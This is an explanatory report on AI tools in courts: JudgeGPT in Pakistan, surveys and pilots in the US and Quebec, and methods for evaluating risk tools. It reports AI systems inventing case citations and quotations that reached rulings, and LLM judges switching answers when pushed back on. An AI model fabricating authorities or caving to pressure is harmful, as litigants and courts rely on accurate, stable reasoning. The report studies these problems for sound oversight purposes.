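JudgeGPT cost an average of $2,371 a month to run, or about $6 for each person who used it that month. The researchers calculate that each dollar spent saves about $38.50 in judges' salaries. They assume a judge with the tool closes a third more cases, so eight judges can do the work of ten. No court has cut posts, and the researchers describe the figure as a benchmark rather than a realised saving. The figure also leaves out the cost of developing the software, supporting its users and running the course that seems to have made judges use it.

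A safer argument for the tool compares its cost with judges' pay and doesn't depend on the 6.3%. Running the tool costs roughly $78 a year per active judge, and the average salary is about $12,300. If quality didn't fall, an increase of less than 1% in a judge's output would cover that cost. An effect that small would be almost impossible to detect in district statistics.

### The Supreme Court's conditions

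While the trial was under way, Pakistan's Supreme Court set out how judges may use AI in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, an eviction case between two brothers that had taken more than seven years. According to the High Court of Sindh's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025), the court praised the academy for introducing JudgeGPT but warned about invented references and automation bias. Judges may use AI for research and drafting, but must check what it produces and make the decision themselves. The court considers it misconduct to delegate core judicial functions to AI, according to Daily Times' *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict* (2025). Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, who wrote the ruling, had supported JudgeGPT's development, and the researchers thank him for it.

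That condition is hard to reconcile with the chat logs, which show judges handing over a substantial part of their work in about one conversation in five. The same prompt may come from a judge who pastes the tool's suggestion into an order, and so delegates the decision, or from one who reads the suggestion and then reasons independently, and so presumably does not.

Geo News (2026) reported that on 29 April 2026 the National Judicial (Policy Making) Committee issued the guidelines the court had asked for. The *National Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Institutions of Pakistan* allow AI for legal research, initial summaries, sample drafts and organising evidence, but require judges to record their own reasoning. Anyone who uses AI in a court document must also be able to identify the parts it generated and explain how they checked those parts, through a standard reporting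 system.

Six months later, the barrister Salahuddin Ahmed warned that using AI in rulings could lead to wrong judgments, according to Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026). His warning was general and isn't evidence of how often AI causes errors in rulings, or whether JudgeGPT causes any. The reporting system could help answer both questions if courts keep its records and lawyers check a random sample of the passages that judges say they have verified.

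## General-purpose AI tools in North American judges' chambers

Most judges in the United States and Canada have decided for themselves whether to use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or the AI features that legal research services such as Westlaw now include. They have done so without a trial like the one in Pakistan, where the judicial academy gave judges one AI assistant, trained them to use it and kept logs. The evidence therefore comes from surveys, small pilots, interviews and mistakes that someone happened to notice.

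### What 112 federal judges reported

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues at Northwestern University surveyed American federal judges in December 2025. They randomly sampled 502 of 1,738 active judges, taking the same share of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied (22.3%). Sixty-nine of the respondents (62%) had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 25 (22%) used one weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research features were the most popular (38%), followed by ChatGPT (29%).

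| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, emails and other unfiled documents | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two rows represent two judges each. Even the basic counts depend on what judges consider AI. Fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools but said a few questions later that they didn't use AI in their work. Three of those fifteen used one of the tools weekly. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) had already warned that some judges may be using generative AI without realizing it.

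A third of the judges allow their staff to use AI, 20% formally ban it, 18% discourage it and 24% have no official policy. These categories don't always match the judges' actual rules, since one judge with a formal ban lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, and another with no official policy forbids staff to draft court documents with AI. About 61% of the judges said that court administrators had not offered them AI training or that they weren't sure whether any had been offered. About three-quarters of those offered training attended.

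Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of nine percentage points either way, but that covers only random sampling error. The larger uncertainty is about the 390 judges who didn't reply. If none of them had used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. If they used it at half the rate of those who replied, it would be 38%. The survey therefore shows that AI was in use in a good number of federal chambers by late 2025, but not that most federal judges use it. It also provides little evidence about differences between types of judge. Bankruptcy judges seem to use AI weekly or daily more than twice as often as district judges, but that compares ten people with six. Most American judges work in state courts, which the survey didn't cover.

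### Pilots in California and Quebec

Some courts have begun to choose tools for their judges. The Los Angeles County Superior Court started testing an assistant from the start-up Learned Hand in February 2026, under a contract worth about $314,000, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). It combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it in civil cases, mainly to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. In Riverside County, seven attorneys are trying it under a $10,000 agreement, mostly for research memos. According to Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, the company says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its tool.

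By May 2026, Learned Hand had published no results from its own tests of accuracy and bias. Los Angeles officials said they evaluate the tool every quarter against what they expect of a law clerk, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but wouldn't describe their criteria in detail. The Los Angeles contract already allows the court to extend the tool to criminal motions, including requests to exclude evidence and challenges to convictions. In Riverside, the court's chief executive said it had no set criteria for expanding its test.

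A Los Angeles spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows its use in live cases. Testing on decided motions is a safe way to check accuracy, but it can't show whether the tool changes rulings. In live cases, the parties might never know the tool was used, because both counties require disclosure only when generative AI wrote the whole document.

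The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) summarizes a 98-day test with 22 volunteer judges, which ended in March 2026. The court gave them nine AI assistants, each for a narrow task such as editing, translation or finding provisions of the Civil Code. It didn't authorize the assistants to draft judgments or interpret the law. The judges used them in 893 sessions, or about three per judge per week, and more than half were with the writing assistant.

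The court also scored the assistants on 90 test questions. Scores ranged from 9.3 to 9.8 out of 10 for writing and translation, and from 7.8 to 9.0 for legal research. The testing revealed a hallucination by the citation-checking assistant. Partway through the pilot, a Microsoft update changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to retest everything. A good score may therefore not stay valid for long.

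No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but volunteers' own accounts are weak evidence. The court staggered access, so some judges started late and others lost the tools midway. This could have allowed the court to compare judges' work with and without AI, but the published summary compares only their experiences. Judges who lost access were much less positive.

### From chronology to draft ruling

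Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas who co-wrote the Northwestern survey, described his routine to Wu. Before a hearing, he gives an AI tool the court filings and has it produce a timeline and a list of each side's claims. He may then ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. After deciding a case in an area of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling.

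The tool may have the most room to influence a case in the early steps, which look clerical. Rodriguez gave the example of an age discrimination case in which one side asks him to rule without a trial. He would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. Checking the output catches made-up statements much better than omissions. If the testimony contains ten discriminatory remarks and the tool finds eight, he can confirm all eight against the transcript, but nothing prompts him to look for the other two. If one of those came from the manager who fired the plaintiff, it could determine whether the case goes to trial.

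Law clerks also miss things, and Rodriguez says the timeline saves them between 30 minutes and an hour. Whether the tool makes the outcome better or worse depends on whether it misses more than the clerks do, and on whether the judge still reads the file.

A judge who uses an AI tool to prepare questions for counsel, and asks it only for the weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument, will probably give the plaintiff's lawyer a harder hearing. Asking for the weaknesses in the defendant's argument too would easily fix this.

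An AI draft written after the judge has decided can still affect the decision, though less than an earlier draft could. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes discover that the reasons don't justify the decision. A fluent draft may keep them from noticing a weak step in the reasoning. Rodriguez says he does his own preparation and treats AI as "an extra set of eyes".

### Invented cases in rulings

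In 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued documents containing errors made by AI. According to Wu, the errors included citations of cases that don't exist, false descriptions of a plaintiff's allegations and made-up quotations. The judges blamed a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Lawyers in the cases spotted the errors, and the judges corrected them.

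In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported on a Quebec Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment cites invented Supreme Court of Canada rulings, according to National Magazine's *Where’s the source for this?*. A lawyer's commentary, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), treats the judge's use of AI as fact, but National Magazine reports that nobody has established it.

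Arbitration Matters' *Québec* reports that the same court annulled an arbitrator's award in 2026 because the arbitrator had relied on non-existent authorities that AI seemed to have generated.

These cases show that judges can miss invented law, but not how often, because the only known errors are those that someone found and reported. One judge in the Northwestern survey described a clerk who had an AI tool write a memo she had already written herself. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo were fake. Legal research tools make fewer errors, but a 2024 Stanford University study that Wu cites still found errors in 17% to 33% of queries. The two companies whose tools it tested say they have improved them a lot since.

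Neals responded by banning generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Rodriguez, three other judges and a law professor published a guide for American judges based on the model code of judicial conduct. In Canada, only three courts told Canadian Lawyer that they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI. Staff introduced the errors in both American cases, so this gap is serious if those cases are typical.

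### Quebec's guidelines

The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* sets out common rules for judges, which the chief judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed on 31 August 2026. The rules allow AI for secondary tasks, such as correcting or translating a judge's own text, and advise against it for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome and writing the reasons. They don't apply to Rodriguez, who works in Texas, but his routine shows how strict they are.

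| What Rodriguez does with AI | Quebec's position |
|---|---|
| Gets a timeline from the filings | Acceptable only for facts the judge has already identified |
| Finds statements that appear discriminatory | Advised against, because the tool would be interpreting evidence |
| Looks for weaknesses in an argument | Advised against as legal reasoning |
| Drafts a ruling after deciding | Advised against, except for purely descriptive passages that the judge fully checks |

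The guidelines sensibly distinguish between repeating what a witness said and choosing which parts matter. In practice, this distinction is hard to maintain because summarizing always involves choosing what to leave out.

The guidelines permit only narrow uses of AI. Judges may not have it edit or translate a draft judgment, and they shouldn't give it notes on a pending case or any confidential or identifying information. One reason is that the courts had no approved, secure tool when they signed the guidelines, although the Superior Court's pilot had ended five months earlier with a proposal to make the most popular assistants permanent.

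The guidelines are presented as recommendations, but one passage prohibits judges from using AI to determine an outcome or formulate reasons. Lee points out that judges don't have to disclose their use of AI. A losing party who suspects a judge used it can do little except check the citations. That wouldn't reveal whether the judge had asked a chatbot who should win and then written sound reasons for its answer.

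### How easily AI judges change sides

When a judge asks a chatbot to weigh two briefs, its answer may depend on which side has the better writer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this by having language models act as both advocates and judges. They chose 15 appeals that had divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, so competent lawyers could defend either answer.

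Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner. The researchers varied at random which advocate argued which side. A judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy would therefore choose each advocate about half the time, and the study measures how far the results depart from half:

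persuadability = |wins by A − wins by B| / (2 × number of contests).

If advocate A wins 75 of 100 contests and B wins 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. Among the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that range was 66% to 79%.

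A low persuadability score isn't always good. The least persuadable judge, a small model called GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, changed its answer in 58% of contests when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides, which suggests that it was mostly guessing.

The large commercial models changed their answers in 11% to 18% of contests when the order changed. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to the order, but models also vary when they answer the same question twice. Without any arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time. Reversing the order changed 18% of its answers, so order clearly mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time. Reversing the order changed 11% of its answers, which may be ordinary variation.

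In another test, closer to how a judge might use a chatbot, the researchers gave each model an argument against its first decision. With the larger of two reasoning allowances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides 11% of the time when it saw the argument without its earlier answer, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to that answer. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning switched less often when the argument came as a reply, 11% of the time compared with 17%. With some models, then, a judge who tests her view by arguing with the chatbot may change its answer just by pushing back.

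Human judges also respond to good advocacy, and should. The study had no human judges for comparison, so it can't show that the models are too easy to persuade. It also used only hard cases, where arguments should matter most, and models from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. It is also unclear whether the winning arguments were better law. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100, barely more than chance. But both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, and that model was the most successful at persuading the AI judges.

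### Records that would show influence

Almost no one has measured uptake in these chambers. As with JudgeGPT, there is often no recommendation to compare with the ruling. Judges also choose which cases to use a chatbot in. If Rodriguez uses AI drafts only in areas he knows well, those rulings may be better than his others simply because he knows those areas.

The survey measured how often judges use AI, but not whether it changes their decisions. In Quebec's pilot, the court counted sessions but kept the conversations private, even from its own leadership. That protects judges' independence, but nobody could compare the AI's answers with what the judge later wrote.

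To measure a tool's influence, a court would need to record for each case the tool and its version, the documents and questions the judge or clerk gave it, its answers, each draft and the final ruling. The version matters because of updates like the one in Quebec. The records have to include clerks' use, or a judge who never opens a chatbot could appear unaffected by a memo written by a chatbot.

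The most useful record would be the judge's own view before she consults the tool. Quebec's guidelines come close to recommending this, with an optional checklist that covers whether the judge did her own analysis first and kept a record of it. Judges also change their minds without AI, so the court would need the same records from similar cases in which nobody used it. Suppose judges change their first view in nine of 100 motions after reading an AI memo, and in six of 100 similar motions after reading a clerk's. The AI memo then accounts for about three more changes per 100 than the clerk's, and the court could read the files in which judges changed their views to see whether the changes were improvements.

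## How a court can evaluate a tool and its use

Most published evaluations lack a good comparison between cases decided with a tool and similar cases decided without one. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements*, reviewed 22 studies of about 1.4 million people. Only one assigned people at random, while 17 compared periods before and after a tool was introduced.

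The reviewers pooled the 13 studies with usable figures and got an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. For a court that had been jailing 50% of defendants, that would mean a fall to about 39%. The reviewers wrote that people were "63% as likely" to be locked up, which overstates the fall, because 39 is 78% of 50. But more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, and the result was no longer statistically significant when those studies were excluded (p = 0.122). Many courts had also changed other policies when they adopted the tool, and incarceration was already falling across the United States.

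Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a tool changed judges' decisions. The county adopted the Public Safety Assessment in June 2014. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) used 93,950 cases to compare what happened with a projection of the county's earlier trends. By December, 36% of low-risk defendants had money bail, compared with a projected 50%. However, most of the change came at an earlier magistrate hearing, before anyone had calculated a score. Judges' later decisions matched the recommendation in 61.5% of cases, but there was little sign that the score had changed them. The judges had also been getting scores from another tool since 2011.

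MDRC's summary of the same title reports no evidence that the reforms affected new charges. The detailed report is less reassuring, because 32% of moderate-risk defendants faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with a projected 28.5%, and 45% of high-risk defendants did, compared with a projected 40%. A change in the mix of cases may explain the higher rates, but a study of this kind can't determine whether it does.

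Evidence on race is also thin. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviewed 21 American articles on whether tools widen racial gaps in decisions. Ten found no change, eight found smaller gaps and three found harm, though in one of them the people treated more harshly were white. Only six of the 21 articles got a strong quality rating. These categories also omit important details. One of the three articles counted as finding harm is Stevenson and Doleac's working paper on Virginia, whose statewide estimate showed no clear change in the racial gap. And "no change" can mean that an existing gap remained. In Mecklenburg County, low-risk Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as low-risk white defendants to be jailed initially, both before and after the reform.

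A court can avoid many of these problems if it plans the evaluation before it switches the tool on.

### Choosing an outcome and checking the tool

The court first has to decide what outcome the tool should predict. Rearrest depends partly on where police patrol, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that don't, such as missed court dates. The follow-up period also matters. Viljoen and colleagues describe an early report that reoffending fell after the PSA's adoption. Stevenson later traced the apparent drop to delays in processing cases. Counting events over the same period for everyone, such as six months after release, would prevent that kind of error.

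Next, the court should test the tool on its own recent cases. For four of the pretrial tools in their review, Viljoen and colleagues couldn't find any validation study. The court should compare predicted and actual rates at each score, separately for each racial group and for men and women, and then count errors at the cutoff it plans to use. It should do both checks because a tool can pass one and fail the other.

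Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 released people, and in both groups half of those who score 5 or more miss court, as do a fifth of those who score lower. A score then means the same thing in both groups. But if 300 people in the first group score 5 or more and only 100 in the second do, restricting everyone with those scores would wrongly restrict about 21% of the people in the first group who would have come to court, and about 6% in the second. The court should decide before launch whether it can accept that difference.

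### Running the tool silently

Testing a tool on old records can't show whether it will work in a busy court. Hospitals increasingly test software with a silent trial, in which a fixed version of the model runs on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for such trials, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

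Public agencies can also test a tool before using it in decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022, while staff continued to allocate rental assistance as usual. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, about the share that tests on older data had predicted. Only 12 had received assistance, which showed the agency that its existing process was missing many of these people. It planned a randomised trial next.

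In a court, staff would calculate a score and a recommendation for every case and store them where judges can't see them. This would reveal missing records and late scores. (At one site in the review by Viljoen and colleagues, staff assessed only 42% of eligible young people.) It would also show how often each judge's decisions already match the tool's recommendations, a baseline for measuring uptake later.

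A silent test also suits language-model assistants. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends recording the model's output alongside normal work before anyone acts on it. A court could have the model write memos on 200 motions and pay lawyers to check their citations after the judge has ruled.

A hosted model is harder to keep fixed. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), companies can change a hosted model's hidden instructions, search settings or request routing without changing its public name. Six of the nine providers in the study also had terms that could discourage outside testing. A court should therefore negotiate the right to test, and rerun the same questions every month to catch unannounced changes.

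### Randomising cases, judges or courts

After the silent period, the court can show the tool's output in some cases and withhold it in others. The assignment should be random, as it was in Dane County, where researchers compared the two groups to estimate changes in errors that nobody can count directly. The court has to choose what to randomise.

| Unit | Spillover | Precision | Fairness to defendants |
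|---|---|---|---|
| Case or defendant | High, because a judge can apply what she learns from some cases to others | Best | Two people before the same judge get different treatment by lottery |
| Judge | Lower, though judges talk to each other | Much lower | Treatment depends on which judge a defendant gets, as it already does |
| Court | Lowest, and the trial includes changes in what staff and lawyers do | Lowest, unless many courts take part | Everyone in a court gets the same treatment, but some courts wait longer |

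Spillover can distort a trial's results in either direction. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* describes a model in which judges respond more to scores when they see them more often. Suppose the tool recommends release in 30 of every 100 cases where a judge would otherwise set bail. If she sees a score in every case, she gets used to relying on the tool and follows 60% of these recommendations, which changes 18 decisions. If she sees a score in only half her cases, she follows 40% of the recommendations she sees. The estimate from the trial would then be 12 changed decisions per 100, a third below the effect of full adoption.

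If a judge tires of warnings that people are high-risk, a test that shows her half as many will make the tool look more influential than it would be in daily use. The Dane County team found no significant spillover, but their test shuffled the order of cases, which leaves the judge's overall exposure to scores unchanged. It therefore couldn't detect effects of changing that exposure.

Randomising judges largely avoids this problem but makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose 60 judges hear 200 cases each and release half of defendants on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between judges. If the court randomises cases, the estimated effect on release has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If it gives the tool to 30 judges but not the other 30, the standard error is about 2.7 points, because one group may happen to contain more of the lenient judges. Uptake was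 about six points in Dane County and Utah, and randomising judges in this example would miss an effect of that size about 40% of the time.

Data from the silent period can recover much of this loss. If the court also has 200 silent cases for each judge, it can compare how much each judge changed. The standard error then falls to about 1.3 points, provided that judges' habits are otherwise stable and they respond to the tool in similar ways.

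A court with enough judges could combine the designs. It could show scores to a third of its judges in every case, to another third in a random half of cases, and never to the rest. Comparing the first two groups would reveal whether exposure matters.

Objections to a lottery over a tool that might affect someone's liberty are strong if good evidence already shows that the tool helps, but no such evidence exists for most of these tools. A court that introduces a tool for everybody at once is also experimenting on defendants, and it will learn much less. A court that runs a lottery should still tell defence lawyers about the trial and publish its rules.

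### What 100 cases say about one judge

Courts will want to know which judges use the tool. The figures for individual judges are much noisier than they look. If a judge agrees with the recommendation in 60 of 100 cases, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

So her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Uptake is harder to measure because it is the difference between two such rates, one with the tool and one without. With 100 cases in each group, the standard error of uptake is about 4.9 × √2, or 6.9 percentage points.

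Now suppose that judges' true uptake varies around the average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The noise in each estimate is then larger than the real differences between judges. The best guess for a judge lies somewhere between her own estimate and the average for all judges, and statisticians call moving it towards the average shrinkage. The weight on her own estimate is

5² / (5² + 6.9²) = 0.34.

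If average uptake is 6 points and her estimate is 20, the best guess is 6 + 0.34 × (20 − 6), or about 11 points. For a colleague whose estimate is −8, and who seems to do the opposite of what the tool advises, the best guess is about +1.

| Cases with the tool, and same number without | Standard error | Weight on the judge's own estimate | Best guess when the estimate is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 points | 0.34 | 10.8 points |
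| 400 | 3.5 points | 0.68 | 15.5 points |
| 770 | 2.5 points | 0.80 | 17.2 points |

A ranking of judges based on 100 cases per group would mostly reflect chance. If one judge's estimate is 10 points above another's, there is more than one chance in four that the lower-ranked judge actually responds more to the tool. Shrinking the estimates toward the average doesn't fix this. If every judge has the same number of cases, shrinkage makes the gaps between judges more realistic but leaves their order unchanged. It changes the order when caseloads differ, because judges with few cases tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a raw ranking, and shrinkage pulls them toward the middle.

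The court can estimate the true standard deviation between judges from the same data. If the judges' estimates have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, their variance is about 72. Subtracting the 48 that noise alone would produce leaves 24, so the true standard deviation is about 5 points. With only a dozen judges, this calculation is very rough. Shrinkage also pulls the estimate for a truly unusual judge towards the average, just as it does for judges whose figures are extreme by chance, so a surprising figure is a reason to collect more cases.

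Even a precise ranking of judges would measure how much the tool influences them, not how good their decisions are. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who made better decisions than the algorithm and judges who made worse ones overrode it about equally often. A court could reasonably use these estimates to see how much judges vary, or to give each judge private feedback with a margin of error, but it shouldn't use them to discipline anyone.

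### Logs, drift and stopping rules

For each case, the court should store the tool's version, the score, the recommendation, whether and when the judge opened it, the decision, and any conditions. If the tool is an assistant, the court should also keep the chat logs.

The log should include the judge's reason for each override, ideally chosen from a short list with room for a sentence of explanation. To avoid discouraging overrides, the court could also ask for reasons in a random tenth of the cases where the judge agreed with the tool, or make the form equally short for agreements and overrides. The court could then check which reasons are sound. For example, some judges may jail defendants "because of the victim's statement." If similar defendants released by more lenient judges are no riskier than others, that reason deserves less weight.

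There is some evidence that staff can spot bad scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child-welfare hotline. Workers there were less likely to follow the recommendation when the system displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A court that makes overrides too difficult could lose this safeguard.

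Drift means that a tool's predictions become less accurate as laws, policing or defendants change. One exercise in the textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) is to write a monitoring plan with a check on calibration, a check for drift, a measure of harm and a rule for retraining or withdrawing the model. A court could start by counting the people who miss court. If 400 people with a certain score are released in a quarter and the tool predicts that 30% will miss court, the court should expect a count of about 120, with chance variation usually between 102 and 138. A court that checks six scores every quarter makes 24 checks a year, so it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Waiting until the count for a score falls outside its range two quarters in a row would prevent most false alarms.

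The court should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For example, it might suspend the tool if detention is clearly higher with the tool than without it, or if errors rise for one racial group. The rules should name who can suspend the tool and limit how often anyone checks the results, since repeated checks will eventually show an alarming difference by chance.

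A rule for tools that have no effect is just as important. Pennsylvania's sentencing label stayed on the form although most of the judges Pruss interviewed ignored it. A court could decide in advance to drop a tool if judges' use of it after two years is below a level that would justify its cost. Two years is a sensible minimum because judges in Kentucky and Virginia responded less to their tools over time.

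### When the tool changes its own data

Once judges use a tool, it affects the records developers will use to update it. Suppose 100 people have the highest score. Half of them have a warning sign in their files that the formula doesn't use. If released, 30 of these 50 would miss court, as would 10 of the other 50. At first, judges release everyone, and 40% miss court. Then the court adopts the tool. A high score prompts judges to read the file closely and jail the 50 people with the warning sign, so only 20% of those released miss court.

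A developer who retrains the model on these newer cases will conclude that people with this profile carry a 20% risk, although the rate fell because the tool worked. The new version may then recommend releasing all of them, and if judges follow it, the number who miss court will return to 40 of 100. Retraining can cause the same error when a high score leads to text reminders or supervision that gets people to court.

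A high score can also lead to another high score later. People in jail have a reason to plead guilty if that gets them out sooner, and MDRC suggests that this may be why guilty pleas and convictions fell in Mecklenburg County when more defendants went home. If a judge jails a defendant because of a high score and he pleads guilty to get out, the conviction can add points to his next PSA score, even though he may have behaved no differently from someone who went home.

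Recording what the judge saw and ordered lets developers separate some of these effects. A more reliable safeguard is to withhold the score in a small random share of cases, perhaps 5%, for as long as the tool is in use. In those cases, outcomes would still be missing for anyone the judge jailed, but the score would affect who was in the data only through what judges had learned from other cases. Comparing these cases with the rest each year would also show whether judges were relying on the score less. The drawback is that some defendants never get whatever benefit the tool brings, which becomes harder to justify as evidence of that benefit grows.

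### Advice for people who will override it

Developers usually build a tool to be as accurate as possible on its own, as the researchers did when they tested their model on New York's past cases. If judges will follow only some of its advice, a different tool may produce better decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this idea with 1,083 people in an online hiring game.

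Each participant decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good, as participants could see from a chart, but only 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were. For each personality type, the standard algorithm recommended the decision that was right most often. The "complementary" algorithm did the same but based its recommendations only on the sales and communications applicants, because people needed no help with the engineers.

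| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions that departed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Standard | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

People overrode the complementary advice more often but made better decisions with it, so an evaluator who looked only at how often people agreed with the advice would have chosen the wrong algorithm. People with the complementary advice also did better than the standard algorithm alone, which would have been right 76% of the time. Two other versions gave no advice about some applicants, and people using them were right 79% and 80% of the time.

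A court taking this approach would build a tool around the cases that judges get wrong, such as the safest and riskiest defendants in New York. But participants in the game knew exactly how jobs, personalities and ability were related, and there was a right answer for every applicant. A court would have to use incomplete data on outcomes to estimate where its judges err, and judges might respond differently once the advice changed.

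The complementary algorithm also raises a fairness problem, because for one personality type it advised against hiring some good engineers and relied on participants to ignore that advice. A court would struggle to defend a recommendation to detain someone if the tool's designers had expected the judge to reject it, particularly if a tired judge accepted it. Giving no recommendation in such cases would be safer, even if it worked slightly less well.

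Judges might also make better decisions about when to override a score if they knew how uncertain it was. The best recent field evidence comes from a college admissions study that did not show staff how uncertain the scores were. Lee and colleagues built two models of similar accuracy for a selective American university and, for each of 19,545 applications, showed staff the score from one of them, chosen at random. The models put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. When the two scores differed, showing the higher one instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33.

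Lee and colleagues are a little too confident in concluding that which score staff saw had little effect on decisions. When staff saw the lower score, only about 4% of these applicants got in. The 95% interval for the change in that rate when staff saw the higher score runs from a small fall to a rise of about 1.1 percentage points, which would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

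The design is useful for courts because it gives nobody a score from a model known to be worse. A court could extend it by telling judges, in a random half of cases, when a second model disagrees with the first. Pennsylvania's parole board already saw a reliability label with each forecast, but Berk compared hearings with and without the whole forecast, so his results can't show what the label added. Unlike Wisconsin's written warning, a note about disagreement would identify particular scores that judges should re-examine. The court would then test whether judges who see the note override those scores more often and still trust the rest.
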